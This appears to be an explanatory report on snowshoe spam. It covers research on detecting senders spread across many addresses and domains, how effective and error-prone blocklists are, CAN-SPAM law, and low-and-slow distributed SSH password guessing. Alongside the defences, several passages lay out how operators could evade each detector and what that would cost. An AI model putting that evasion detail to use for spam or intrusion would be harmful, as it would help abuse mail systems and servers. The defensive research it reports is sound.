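An operator who runs thousands of addresses usually manages them with the same software, suppliers and mailing list, so the addresses resemble one another in measurable ways. Researchers have looked for these resemblances in the timing and targets of the mail, the senders' position in the network, their domains and the messages themselves. Linking the addresses lets a defender judge them as a group, but it shows only that they share an operator. An honest company's servers also resemble one another, so the defender still needs evidence that this operator sends spam.

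### Whom the addresses write to, and when

In the 2007 study that measured how slowly blocklists reacted, Ramachandran and colleagues also built SpamTracker, a filter that classified senders by whom they wrote to rather than by their identity. They called this behavioural blacklisting, and they assumed that spammers replace their sending addresses more often than their mailing lists. If an operator divides one list at random among 500 machines, each machine sends to roughly the same mix of domains, and so will any machine that later replaces it.

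SpamTracker counted the messages each address sent to each of 115 domains over six hours, giving each address a row of 115 numbers. A clustering algorithm grouped known spammers with similar rows and averaged the rows in each group. A new address with row r has a similarity of r·c/|c| to a group with average c, and its spam score is its highest similarity to any group. For example, with three domains and one group whose average is (4, 3, 0), an address with the row (4, 3, 0) scores 5. An address that sends twice as much in the same proportions scores 10, and one that sends only to the third domain scores 0.

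The researchers tested SpamTracker on 620 emails that the provider's filters had accepted from senders who were blocklisted within the next month. It gave 65 of them, about 10%, a score above 5. A threshold of 10 would have blocked about 5% of all the mail the provider accepted, but the researchers couldn't properly measure how many of those blocks were false positives, because the provider estimated that 15% of its accepted mail was spam. The same threshold would have caught only 10% of the mail the provider rejected.

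Senders can still evade this filter by spreading their mail across many addresses. An address's score can't exceed the number of messages it sent in the window, so it must send at least six messages to the monitored domains in six hours to score above 5. About 30% of the rejected mail came from addresses that had sent just one message. A longer window or a view of more domains would help catch these senders, and the researchers suggested that large webmail providers and filtering companies already had the data. *A Dynamic Reputation Service for Spotting Spammers* (Ramachandran, Hao and colleagues, 2008) developed the idea into a real-time service called SpamSpotter.

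An operator could avoid matching a known group by giving each sending address a different set of domains to write to, but a simple threshold would catch some of the addresses because spamtraps are concentrated in certain domains. The operator could instead copy the mix of domains that an honest sender writes to, though Ramachandran and colleagues expected this to force spammers to send less or reach fewer people.

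### Where the addresses are

A later system needed much less mail from each sender. Hao, Syed and colleagues, in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, used 13 features, several of which a receiver can work out from the first packet of a connection. Their data came from two weeks of logs, from October and November 2007, on one server of the security company McAfee's reputation service. That server handled about 25 million messages a day from 1.3 million addresses.

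Most spam at that time came from botnets, so the last column of this table is an inference from how snowshoe operators have worked.

| What SNARE measured | Difference between spam and legitimate mail | Would it expose a snowshoe server? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from sender to recipient | 90% of legitimate mail travelled 2,500 miles or less, but only 28% of spam did | Only if the recipients are far away |
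| Gaps between the sender and the 20 nearest sending addresses | Smaller for spam | Yes in a full block, less so in small scattered ones |
| Local time of sending | Legitimate mail followed the working day, and spam followed the hours when computers were switched on | No, because a rented server runs all day |
| Open ports for mail and web services | 90% of spamming addresses had none, against 55% of legitimate ones | No, because snowshoe servers often run both services |
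| The network that the address belongs to | 20 networks held 42% of spamming addresses | Yes, if few hosts tolerate the operator |
| Message length | Spam was mostly between 1 and 10 kilobytes, while legitimate mail varied more | Yes, if the operator uses one template |

When set to catch 70% of spam, SNARE misjudged 0.44% of legitimate mail using only the features available from the first packet. Adding the message's length and number of recipients lowered this to 0.29%, and adding a day's history of the sender lowered it to 0.20%. The most useful single feature was the number identifying the sender's network, but SNARE misjudged 0.76% of legitimate mail when it used that feature alone. The feature also puts every honest customer of a network that hosts many spammers at a disadvantage.

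These results somewhat overstate SNARE's accuracy, because the test included only messages that McAfee's own system had classified with certainty. SNARE was also much less accurate on addresses that hadn't appeared in its training data. When it caught 70% of the spam from those addresses, it also misclassified 5.2% of the legitimate mail as spam, 26 times the earlier rate. Snowshoe operators depend on new addresses, so a defender would probably face an error rate closer to 5.2%.

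Hao and colleagues examined each feature and concluded that a spammer could evade any one of them, but would find it hard to evade them all without sending less effectively. A botnet's owner can't choose where the infected machines are, while a snowshoe operator can choose which networks to use but has to pay for the addresses. At the 2026 price of $150 a month for a /24, eight nearly full blocks provide 2,000 addresses for $1,200 a month. If the operator used only eight addresses in each block, so that none looked crowded, the same number of addresses would require 250 blocks and cost $37,500 a month.

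### How the domains were registered

A snowshoe operator also needs a steady supply of new domains. Hao, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers*, pointed out that finding these domains in spam, or in the DNS lookups it causes, works only after a campaign has begun. Spammers register the domains before then, and buying hundreds of them leaves its own pattern.

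Several of the same researchers then built PREDATOR, which estimates, when a domain is registered, whether the buyer will misuse it. It relies on the habits of people who need many domains, such as buying in bulk to get discounts and registering slight variations on a name, like "home" and "homes", according to Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* (2016). TheDomains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016) reports that the system used 22 features like these and that the researchers studied the registration of 12.8 million .com and .net domains over five months.

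*PREDATOR* (2016) detected 70% of the domains that later appeared on blocklists, with a false positive rate of 0.35%. Buyers were registering more than 80,000 domains a day, so even this low rate would mean up to 280 false alarms daily. Nick Feamster, one of the researchers, suggested that a registrar could respond to a warning by waiting and checking the buyer, which would do less harm than an automatic refusal. Detection at registration could save weeks or even months, which is how long blocklists took to add some of the spammers' domains in CircleID's *New Technique Detects and Eliminates Abusive Domains at Time of Registration* (2016).

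The registrant's name, address, email and phone number would link domains more directly. Desmet's *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in the EU TLD* describes a search for long-running campaigns among 824,121 new .eu registrations from April 2015 to May 2016, of which 20,870 ended up on blocklists. The .eu registry can see these details, and *Premadoma* (2019) presents a system that registries can use to predict malicious intent before a domain starts working. Outside researchers can no longer see most of this information because privacy rules and proxy services hide it.

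Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, have tested what remains possible without it. *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches* examined 16.6 million domains registered under generic endings such as .com in the first three months of 2025. The researchers grouped domains that had the same registrar, the same name servers and nearly the same creation time, with no more than five seconds between one registration and the next. PREDATOR had used only the registrar and a five-minute window, so it could easily group unrelated buyers together. As a further precaution, the ICANN researchers kept only batches of 10 to 1,000 domains whose names also showed signs of a common origin.

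These batches contained 16% of all new domains but 45.7% of those that blocklists associated with spam. One registrar checked a sample against its customer records and found no mistakes among batches of 10 or more, so the links seem reliable. But a shared buyer is weak evidence of abuse. By the study's figures, about 24% of the domains in these batches were on spam lists, compared with 8% of all new domains. The rest could include defensive registrations, domains used by advertising networks, and spam domains that nobody had reported.

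Linking domains into a batch becomes more useful once one of them is known to be bad. One batch of malware domains, registered on 2 January 2025, included 24-gg123, 25-gg123 and 26-gg123. The researchers show ten domains from this batch. Blocklists added eight of them on various dates over the next six days and never added the other two during the study. Anyone who had linked the batch could have blocked all ten after the first report.

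The researchers applied this rule to domains used for phishing, malware and botnet control. Starting from 79,000 blocklisted domains, they identified 289,000 more, of which only 23,000 later appeared on a blocklist. A manual check of a sample found no false positives among the batches, but because more than nine in ten of the additional domains were still unlisted, a defender would want further evidence before blocking them all. The researchers suggest requiring, for instance, that at least 10% of a batch already be listed.

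A buyer can keep domains from forming a batch by spacing out the purchases or using several registrars and sets of name servers. Cheadle and colleagues expect this to take more time, effort and money, but they didn't measure how much.

### How the domains are set up

Mail from a domain without an SPF record looks suspicious, so an operator who uses many sending hosts has to list them in public DNS records. Anyone can look up these records before the first message goes out.

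Van der Toorn, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues used this in *Melting the Snow* (2017) to search specifically for snowshoe domains. They reasoned that a domain set up for hundreds of sending hosts would have unusually many address or mail-server records, or an unusually long text record, which holds the SPF rules. Most earlier work had used records of other people's lookups, so it could find a domain only once somebody used it. *Melting the Snow* instead used data from OpenINTEL, a project that queries more than 60% of the world's registered domains every day.

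Each day they kept only the domains with extreme records, which left an average of about 2,700 to 57,000 domains, depending on how strict the cut-off was. A classifier then evaluated each domain on 35 numerical features, such as the number of IP addresses, networks, countries and mail servers it used, and the number of addresses listed in its SPF record. The most informative feature was whether the name in the DNS reply matched the name in the query, followed by the numbers of IPv4 addresses and mail servers.

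The researchers trained the classifier on a week of data from April 2017. They labelled a domain as spam if it or an IP address in its records was on one of four public blocklists. For the legitimate examples, they took an equal number of domains from Alexa's list of the million most popular sites.

They compared a dozen types of classifier on the following day's data and chose the one with the highest precision, the share of flagged domains that really are spam. They used precision because they considered losing an honest message much worse than letting spam through. The chosen classifier was a version of AdaBoost, which normally trains a series of models, each trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones, but this version used only one model. Its precision was 98.4%. It found 6,688 of the 14,530 spam domains, or 46%, and wrongly flagged 110 of the 10,851 others. A simpler method,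 Gaussian naive Bayes, found 92% of the spam domains but wrongly flagged 2,075 others.

The chosen classifier ran daily from 24 May to 5 September 2017 and flagged 35,004 domains. Of these, 32,677 (93.35%) were on a public blocklist at some point during the study.

| When a blocklist listed the flagged domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already, or less than two days later | 30,705 | 87.72% |
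| 2 to 104 days later | 1,972 | 5.63% |
| Not during the study | 2,327 | 6.65% |

For most domains, then, the classifier gained little or no time. Its new contribution was the 4,299 domains in the bottom two rows. Blocklists later confirmed only 46% of those, although some had little time to be listed before the study ended. The classifier was at least 60 days ahead of the blocklists on 949 of the 1,972 domains in the middle row. The longest lead was 104 days, the full length of the study, so some of the real leads may have been longer.

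The researchers also tried their list at SURFnet, which filters mail for most of the universities and colleges connected to the Dutch research network. Its filter adds up points from many tests, tags a message as spam at 5 points and discards it above 10. For the trial, a match with the list added only 0.1 points, so that a mistake would rarely change what happened to a message.

Over about three months, 130 of the listed domains appeared in 3,773 emails. In 1,695 of those emails, the domain was not yet on any public blocklist, and 1,135 of these scored below 5 and so reached their recipients untagged. Adding one point to the score of emails with a listed domain would have tagged 19% of the 1,135, and adding two points would have tagged 52%, or about 590. Although that is a small number for a large mail service, SURFnet said these were the messages that slipped past its filters, and it decided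 to adopt the list at two points. For privacy reasons, the researchers never saw the messages' text and only occasionally saw a subject line, so they couldn't confirm that all 590 were spam.

### What a blocklist can't confirm

Van der Toorn and colleagues used blocklists both to train their classifier and to test its results, so the 93.35% measures agreement with blocklists. Flagging an honest domain counted as a success if a blocklist included it by mistake, and flagging a domain that sent spam counted as a possible error if no list included it. A domain with many IP addresses might also have had more chances to match a list of bad addresses, which would exaggerate the connection between large records and spam.

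In a later paper, *Looking beyond the horizon*, van der Toorn and Sperotto (2018) acknowledge that blocklists are rarely perfect and that their operators seldom reveal their methods. Some operators may already use the same kind of prediction, so a classifier that agrees with their blocklist could have learned to copy it.

This problem affects most of this research, since PREDATOR's test also used blocklists and SNARE's used McAfee's scores. It matters most for operators nobody has caught, who are missing from the known spammers in the training data and may even be among the honest examples. The studies therefore show that defenders can recognise scattered operations of the kinds they already know, but they can't show how many others exist.

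### Shared SPF rules

In *Early Detection of Spam Domains with Passive DNS and SPF*, Fernandez, Korczyński and Duda (2022) examined the contents of SPF rules and which domains shared them. If two domains authorise the same unusual IP address, one person probably controls both. They built a graph connecting each domain to the addresses and other domains named in its rules. They gave each target a "toxicity" score, the share of the domains pointing to it that were on a spam blocklist. In some parts of the graph, dozens of domains had the same rule and most were already listed, which made the rest suspicious.

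They also counted the kinds of rules each domain used. Legitimate domains more often included the standard rules of a large mail host. Spammers more often used "ptr", an old rule that the SPF standard has advised against since 2014. They may have kept copying an outdated configuration. The researchers also measured bursts of lookups. When a campaign starts, receivers around the world request the domain's SPF record at almost the same time, and the traffic usually drops off within a day and never returns.

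The data covered newly registered domains from May to August 2021. Domains counted as spam if they were both blocklisted and taken down, and as honest if they stayed active and unlisted throughout. This left 2,392 spam domains and 37,832 honest ones. With a false positive rate below 1%, the best classifier detected 74% of the spam domains from a single lookup of the SPF record, and 85% when it also used traffic data. About 70% of the spam domains it detected from the record alone weren't yet on the two commercial blocklists, but 26% appeared there within the next hour, and only 30% took more than a day.

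Toxicity was by far the most important feature, so the method works best on operators who reuse something a blocklist has already connected with spam. The test might also overstate how well the method works. If only one domain points to a target, and that domain is already on a blocklist, the definition of toxicity appears to give the target the maximum score. The classifier would then detect the domain partly from its own listing.

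Spam was also more common in the test than in practice. In practice, 1.5% of new domains with SPF records were on spam lists, compared with 5.9% in the test. In one set of results, the classifier found 71.7% of spam domains and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the others. At those rates, about a third of the domains it flagged in practice would not be on any spam list.

An operator can avoid both the large records and the shared rules, but each remedy makes another trait harder to hide. An SPF entry can cover a range of addresses, so a domain that authorises 2,000 addresses in eight /24s needs only eight entries. If the operator scatters the addresses in blocks of eight to avoid having many close together, the record grows to 250 entries and about 5,000 characters. Giving each block its own domain keeps the records short, but the operator then has to register 250 domains without their being recognisable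 as a batch. Fernandez and colleagues suspected that some spammers instead authorised the whole internet to send their mail, which hides the real servers but is unusual.

### What the messages have in common

The messages in a campaign usually advertise the same thing, so their text can help link them, but wording is also the easiest trait to change. Ramachandran and Feamster pointed out that spammers can easily customise each email, while the people who maintain filters must keep updating them and match texts that are only approximately alike.

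Message length is harder to vary than wording. In SNARE, the average length of a sender's messages over the previous day was the second most useful of the 13 features, and the variation in length was the fourth. Spammers often fill in one template, whereas a legitimate server carries everything from one-line replies to large attachments. Hao and colleagues thought spammers could randomise length fairly easily, but that this might limit what they could send and make a large campaign harder to coordinate. Legitimate newsletters are also uniform in length, so a filter that uses these features can mistake a legitimate bulk mailer for a spammer.

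The page that a message advertises is even harder to vary. In the 2009 NANOG case, for example, many domains led to one website. But several unrelated operations may link to the same shop, because some spammers earn commissions by advertising other people's products. The defender then needs the registration or network evidence to tell the senders apart.

### The price of looking unrelated

The traits that link scattered senders mostly come from the shortcuts that make the operation manageable. One mailing list is easier to maintain than 500, one template can serve every server, and a script can register and configure 100 domains in a minute. Ramachandran and colleagues expected bots in the same botnet to behave alike because their owner had only coarse control over them. Cheadle and colleagues found that batch sizes such as 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 were especially common, particularly among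 abusive domains, presumably because people like to order round numbers.

Automation alone doesn't remove this problem, since a program that invents domain names tends to give them similar lengths and mixes of letters and digits. The operator has to add variation deliberately and keep track of it, so that the right servers still send for the right domains. Somebody must also open and pay for an account for each additional registrar, host or false company.

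Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the operator stands to lose. In the ICANN data, 45.7% of spam domains belonged to a clear batch, compared with 24.2% of phishing domains and 14.3% of the domains used to control botnets. The botnet figure is slightly below the 16% for all new domains, so batch membership didn't set those domains apart. The figure is based on only about 2,400 domains, and a botnet may need few domains anyway. But Cheadle and colleagues suggest that the criminals may have avoided batches on purpose, because losing a control domain hurts them much more than losing a domain hurts a spammer who expected to throw it away within days.

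## Did the defences work, and whom did they block by mistake?

Commercial mail filters now stop nearly all the spam in independent tests, but nobody seems to have published a test that isolates the effect of CSS on snowshoe spam. The best-known figure comes from Spamhaus, which makes the list. In December 2009, two months after announcing CSS, Spamhaus said its testing showed that the list had "more than doubled the effectiveness" of the SBL. It didn't explain what it had measured or on whose mail, and it didn't say how many hosts had dropped listed customers.

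*Blacklists Compared* (2013), a survey by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, gives the claim some outside support. It looked up 96,455 addresses that had connected to a mail server and found 608 on the hand-made SBL and another 518 on CSS, with no address on both. Adding CSS therefore increased the number of matches by 85%.

Those 1,126 addresses were only 1.2% of the total, while the CBL, the list of infected machines, matched 70%. But the survey counted each address once, however much mail it sent. The low end of Spamhaus's estimate for early 2009 was a fifth of all connections. To make that many, 1.2% of addresses would have to connect, on average, about 21 times as often as the others. A server built for bulk mail could easily do that, so the survey can't show whether CSS was finding most snowshoe senders or only a few.

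In July 2009, before CSS existed, Spamhaus's combined list, ZEN, matched 90% of 175,803 connecting addresses, according to SDSC's *Blacklists Compared* (2009). By March 2013 it matched 73%. Both totals include legitimate mail servers, whose share rises when fewer infected machines connect, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the lists got worse.

### How much the lists catch, and how quickly

The most recent independent test, which ran for 16 days in May 2026, measured how eleven filters handled 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones (Răileanu and Luca, 2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review*). Nine filters caught more than 99% of the spam and flagged none of the legitimate messages, although one of the nine blocked two of 53 newsletters.

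Most of these filters are complete products that also examine a message's contents, so their scores don't show how much the blocklists contributed. The published results leave out half of the products tested, whose makers chose to keep their scores private. Much of the test spam came from Project Honey Pot and Abusix, which both run spamtraps, so snowshoe spammers who had removed the traps from their mailing lists would be under-represented. A filter that blocks none of 1,177 legitimate messages could still have a true error rate of about 1 in 400.

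The free version of Rspamd, an open-source filter, did much worse than the commercial products. It caught 68% of the spam and wrongly flagged 39 legitimate messages, or 3.3%.

Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review* (2021) reports that Spamhaus's Data Query Service, a paid version of its lists, caught 99.63% of about 144,000 spam messages and flagged none of 2,914 legitimate ones. The results depend heavily on which version a receiver uses. Miller, writing for the company that sells the paid version, reports in *Are you using the most effective Spamhaus DNS Blocklist service?* (2022) that two Spamhaus services scored 99.54% and 72.22% in a later Virus Bulletin test. The older public service apparently got the lower score.

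Practitioners had praised Spamhaus's accuracy much earlier. In *Spamhaus*, a message to the NANOG list, Black (2010) quotes the spam tester Joel Snyder, who said that Spamhaus easily beat every free service and produced very few false positives, but gave no figures.

Blocklists now list spamming IP addresses much faster than in 2007, when such addresses commonly went unlisted for about two weeks. In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly blocklists reacted to the researchers' own test servers. Spamhaus listed a server's IP address about three minutes after the server began emailing likely spamtraps, while some other blocklists took up to a day. Spamhaus took about six hours to list a domain. These times are close to the best case, because a spammer who has removed most spamtraps from a mailing list might send thousands of messages before reaching one.

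Phishing domains can stay unlisted for much longer. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing reports, took a median of 42.4 days to detect them. Two other lists, PhishTank and OpenPhish, took a median of about four more days to add domains that the group had already found.

Different blocklists also catch different senders. Between March and May 2026, only 54% of the mail that matched Spamhaus's ZEN list also matched SpamCop's list, and only 57% matched Mailspike's, according to Intra2net's *Results for zen.spamhaus.org* (2026). The figures come from the ordinary mail of a few business customers in Central Europe, according to Intra2net's *Data Processing and Interpretation*. This sample avoids the bias of spamtraps but represents very few receivers.

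Combining blocklists doesn't always improve coverage much. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) found that the best free lists identified about half of the machines scanning two large networks for weaknesses. Using all the lists together identified only slightly more, even though they had few entries in common. The study didn't test mail, but it attributes the gaps to the same caution about false positives that limits mail blocklists.

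### Where the spam went next

Snowshoe spam was still growing five years after CSS appeared. Sophos reported in November 2014 that volume was building "at a tremendous pace", and Cisco's measurements showed snowshoe's share of spam doubling over the preceding winter. By then, Sophos was also seeing hit-and-run bursts.

Dohrmann and colleagues at Cisco later compared how often mail servers and readers looked up the domains behind a snowshoe campaign and a hailstorm campaign. Lookups for a typical snowshoe domain peaked at 35 an hour. A hailstorm domain had almost none, then more than 75,000 in an hour, then almost none again. Some hailstorm attacks ended at about the time the fastest traditional defences could update. A blocklist that reacts in three minutes still misses all of a three-minute burst and 30% of a ten-minute one.

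Each of three hailstorm domains that the researchers examined reached only 0.4% to 4% of mail servers, so individual receivers had little chance of detecting a burst from their own records. But whoever registered the sending domain in a campaign for a weight-loss product had used an email address also connected with hundreds of other domains in similar campaigns. Cisco built a system that uses such connections to predict which domains will appear next, so it can block them before the burst starts.

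Sending in bursts gives up the main advantage of snowshoe spam, that each address can stay in use for a long time. An operator who uses each address for a few minutes needs a constant supply of new ones. The timing fits the idea that faster blocklists pushed spammers towards bursts, but cheaper addresses and domains could have had the same effect. Botnets such as Necurs also sent spam in bursts (hailstorm spam), so not all of it came from former snowshoe operators.

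Other spammers now send through accounts and services that already have a good reputation. Răileanu and Luca describe three messages from the 2026 test:

- A phishing message about a suspended Danish domain arrived as a genuine notification from Jira, the software company Atlassian's system for handling support requests. It travelled through Amazon's mail service and carried a valid DKIM signature for an Atlassian domain.
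- A fake purchase order came from a business account at Microsoft 365 that somebody had probably hijacked. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's own filter rated it unlikely to be spam. The harmful link was inside an attached Word document.
- A notice about a salary change came from an ordinary Outlook account, and its attachment led to malware that gives an attacker control of the computer.

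The testers chose these examples because they were notable, so the examples don't show how common the methods are. Unlike snowshoe senders, these spammers use servers that also send a lot of legitimate mail, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's. Receivers can't reasonably block those servers, because doing so would stop far more wanted mail than spam.

Blocklists may have encouraged spammers to use hijacked accounts. Spamhaus's Policy Blocklist covers home and office connections that shouldn't be sending mail directly to other people's servers. Spamhaus says that criminals who control infected devices on these connections now have to send through a provider's mail server, where an administrator can intercept the mail. They generally need a working account to use that server.

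The same list limits what spammers can do with residential proxies, which relay a customer's traffic through somebody's home connection. A receiver that uses the list would refuse mail sent directly from most of those homes. Proxies are probably more useful for signing in to webmail accounts, because the provider sees an ordinary home connection instead of the spammer's server. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much spam depends on them.

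There is therefore stronger evidence that snowshoe spam changed form than that it declined. No continuous data series tracks it past the mid-2010s, and the available counts suggest that spam as a whole is still widely spread. Between March and May 2026, the Cybercrime Information Center counted 3.56 million domains reported for spam, up 7% on the previous quarter. The associated content or spam-sending machines were on 4,264 hosting networks, up from 4,025. These counts rely on reports from three blocklists, so better detection could explain some of the rise.

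### Honest senders on the lists

Spamhaus found some of its false positives only after receivers started using the data. Spamhaus' *Additional protection with an expanding CSS dataset* (2022) announced that new rules, based on senders' long-term behaviour, would add about 1.5 million entries to CSS over four to six months and roughly double its size. Spamhaus began adding the entries gradually on 9 November, because its researchers couldn't rule out false positives until the list was in real use. When it had skipped this precaution before, users had complained loudly.

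When Spamhaus had about 1.4 million addresses listed, users reported "a few false positives", and it stopped using the rules in early February 2023. Its data scientist spent the next month revising them, and they then went back into use with more than 900,000 addresses listed. Entries also expire and Spamhaus was still adding more, so the difference of about 500,000 isn't a count of mistakes. Spamhaus didn't publish how many honest senders it had listed or how much of their mail was refused.

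Even the largest senders often appear on blocklists. Li and colleagues identified 50,987 servers that sent mail for popular websites and email services, and checked them against the lists every 12 hours for two months. 77% of the servers appeared on at least one list, and 17% on one of Spamhaus's. The listed servers included some belonging to Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail. Many of these listings may have been correct, because spammers use those services too, but each one also affected honest people whose mail went through the same server.

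A large provider with a blocklisted server can send mail through another while it resolves the listing. About half of the popular domains in the study had fewer than 20 outgoing servers, and a small company with only one could be unable to send mail to any receiver that used the blocklist.

Some of the evidence behind such listings comes from typing mistakes, because many of the spamtraps that Li and colleagues identified as Spamhaus's were at misspelled versions of popular domains. Customers of Coremail, a Chinese email provider, tried to send 187,990 messages to Spamhaus's traps in 15 months, or about 400 a day. These were a small part of Coremail's mail, but the researchers say they could significantly reduce delivery of the rest.

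Blocking a whole range causes a different kind of mistake, because it can also block legitimate senders who share the range. CircleID's article describes a case where spammers held about 50 addresses in a /24, so blocking the range could have hit up to 206 others. Filtering by content didn't solve the problem, because the spam looked so much like legitimate mail that the filtering team couldn't stop one without stopping the other. A mail administrator who blocked such ranges suggested that honest senders should move elsewhere or join a public list of trusted senders. Either option leaves the work to senders who didn't choose their spamming neighbours and may not know about them.

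New senders start at a disadvantage even if their neighbours are honest. Sophos wanted filters to examine mail from senders with little or no reputation more closely, because it thought they sent "the vast bulk of snowshoe spam". A business that has just set up its first mail server has no reputation either. The CircleID article also advises marketers to use as few addresses and domains as possible, and never to add more just to get past a filter. A company with good reasons to use many of them may therefore have to reorganise its mail to avoid looking like a spammer.

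Small independent servers face similar suspicion. In *Outlook blocked again, but strange response*, a discussion of mail that Microsoft had refused, one participant argued that small businesses that don't authenticate their mail make spammers harder to spot, because from outside they look the same as somebody "warming an IP" (slowly building a new address's reputation). But the participant also ran a server that sent unauthenticated mail, to confirm that students' homework had arrived. The server had previously sent these short confirmations through the university's mail gateway, which kept marking them as spam.

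### Who chooses to block

Spamhaus's defence is that it doesn't block anyone's mail. In December 2009 it said that its role, like that of any blocklist, was to tell recipients where spam comes from so that they can "block, filter or tag it". CSS has a separate reply code, which leaves them that choice. A list's effect also depends on how the recipient applies it. The Policy Blocklist, for example, stops mail sent directly from home computers, but the same people can still send mail through their provider's server.

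Many receivers relied on blocklists to decide which mail to reject. When Li and colleagues sent mail from an address on a Spamhaus list to 15 popular email providers, seven rejected more than 99% of it. In 190 million delivery-failure notices, the researchers also found 307,244 domains whose mail servers had cited a blocklist as the reason for a rejection. More than 90% of these domains used Spamhaus, and about 95% relied on one blocklist provider. Microsoft's Outlook service handled mail for 60% of these domains, so most had probably left the choice of list to Microsoft.

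Relying on one list is risky for receivers too. *SPAM* (2011) pointed out that a blocklist can disappear without warning and leave a network that depends on it unprotected.

A wrongly listed sender has little influence because it is usually not a customer of either the blocklist or the receiver. Li and colleagues suggest that some blocklist operators see rejecting mail as the receiver's responsibility and so have too little reason to protect their lists from manipulation, while most mail providers lack the resources to build their own. Only four of the 29 blocklist providers they studied published allowlists, which protect known senders from accidental listing, and Spamhaus wasn't one of the four.

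### What American law allows

The CAN-SPAM Act lets a business send advertisements to people who never asked for them. The headers and subject line must not mislead, and the message must identify itself as an advertisement, give a postal address and offer a way to opt out. The sender has ten business days to honour an opt-out request. The Act doesn't limit how many servers or domains a sender may use, so spreading mail over 2,000 IP addresses is legal if the operator meets these conditions. The CircleID article concluded that many snowshoe spammers did meet them, since they used their own domains and fixed addresses and printed a PO box in each message.

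Spamhaus opposed the Act because it legalised unsolicited bulk mail and left recipients to stop it. Under Spamhaus's definition of spam, a sender can obey the law and still deserve a listing. But in 2009 Spamhaus described snowshoe spammers' businesses as "in many cases illegal", which seems to contradict the CircleID article.

The disagreement may be about what spammers do after the message arrives. Sophos called snowshoe spam legal in the United States, but also said the senders either never honoured opt-outs or took people off one list and added them to another. Ignoring an opt-out breaks the Act, though recipients would struggle to prove it if the next message came from a company with a different name and mailbox.

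The Act's criminal provisions mainly cover deception. They make it a crime to send bulk commercial mail through a hacked computer, with falsified headers, from accounts or domains registered under a false identity, or from addresses that the sender falsely claims to hold. An operator who forms a real company in Wyoming and rents servers in its name may not have done any of these things, even if the company's name reveals little.

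That is probably one reason few prosecutions followed. Another is that investigators have to trace shell companies and aliases to a person and then prove that the deception was deliberate. Individual recipients can't sue under the Act, so enforcement depends on government agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers that are willing to pay for a case. The Adconion case produced only misdemeanour convictions under the Act, and prosecutors charged Michael Persaud with wire fraud rather than with violating the Act.

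Some other countries require companies to get consent before sending marketing mail. A Canadian resident wrote in the Sophos article that Canada's new opt-in law was already working, but gave no figures. Such a law makes ordinary snowshoe spam illegal without proof of deception, although the authorities still have to identify the sender.

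## Has activity been spread the same way outside email?

Spreading activity thinly across many sources works against any system that judges each source separately and acts only above a threshold, not just email filters. People have also used it to guess passwords, scan a server for openings and copy commercial AI models. Software did the repetitive work in all three cases, but as far as anyone knows, people planned and ran the operations.

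### Guessing passwords from thousands of machines

Administrators control remote computers through Secure Shell (SSH), often logging in with a username and password. Attackers constantly try to guess these logins on any SSH server open to the internet. Programs such as fail2ban and DenyHosts count the failed logins from each address and block any address that fails too often within a set time. An attacker with enough machines can spread the guesses among them so that each address stays below the limit.

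Haugsness's *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses, and never more than 20 in an hour. The machines tried usernames in alphabetical order, starting at "aaa", and were almost perfectly synchronized. The sequence was visible in the combined log, but not in the attempts from an address that tried only one or two names.

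*The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) describes a botnet that spread its password guesses across many addresses and kept breaking into Linux machines for several years. Two decoy servers in Norway recorded 44,513 guesses from 4,158 addresses over 78 days between October 2009 and January 2010, an average of about 11 per address.

In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) searched for such attacks in logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US research centre with about 4,000 employees and visitors. The logs covered 2,243 SSH servers and 12.9 million login attempts, 5.4 million of them using passwords, from January 2005 to December 2012. The researchers first removed 7,476 addresses that an ordinary filter would catch, because each had at least 20 failed logins and no successful ones on one server within an hour.

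They then counted failures across the whole site rather than for each address. They divided the remaining logins into runs of 100 consecutive attempts, about five runs a day. Without an attack, an average of 7 attempts per run failed, with a standard deviation of 4.24. The count varied more than it would if every login had the same independent chance of failing. Some people mistype more than others, and someone who has forgotten a password will fail several times in a row.

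To detect a small but lasting rise, the researchers kept a running total, S. After a run with Y failures, the new total is

S = max(0, previous S + Y − 12)

where 12 is the normal average of 7 plus an allowance of 5. An ordinary run subtracts about 5, so the total stays near zero. If an attacker adds 10 failures to each run, Y averages 17 and each run adds 5. The total passes the alarm level of 20 on the fifth run, after about a day and 50 guesses.

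A lower alarm level catches attacks sooner but causes more false alarms. By Javed and Paxson's model, a level of 10 would detect the same attack in three runs and raise a false alarm about once a month. A level of 20 should raise one every 3,720 runs, or about every two years. (They wrote two a year, which seems to be a slip.) On logs with the attacks removed, the detector raised 12 false alarms, about one every eight months.

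An attacker could still make about 45 guesses a day, nine in each run, without setting off the alarm. That limit applies to all of the attacker's machines combined, so an attacker who went from 45 machines to 4,500 would have to cut each machine from one guess a day to one every 100 days. If the limit applied to each address separately, every extra machine would allow more guesses.

To find the sources behind an alarm, the researchers removed the address with the most failures and checked whether the alarm persisted. About three quarters of the time it didn't, so they attributed the alarm to a single machine. In the other cases, they excluded anyone who had previously logged in from the same address under the same username or one that differed by a single character. They then searched the remaining addresses by hand for groups that had tried the same servers or usernames.

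This process produced 99 apparent attack periods, nine of which were false alarms. In 62 of the other 90, the machines had tried a common set of servers, and in another 25 they had tried the username "root", the standard administrator account. The remaining three had no clear link. The researchers identified 9,306 attacking addresses and wrongly included 37 legitimate ones. They may have undercounted their mistakes, because they treated any address that never logged in successfully as an attacker, and some of those addresses could have belonged to employees who gave up.

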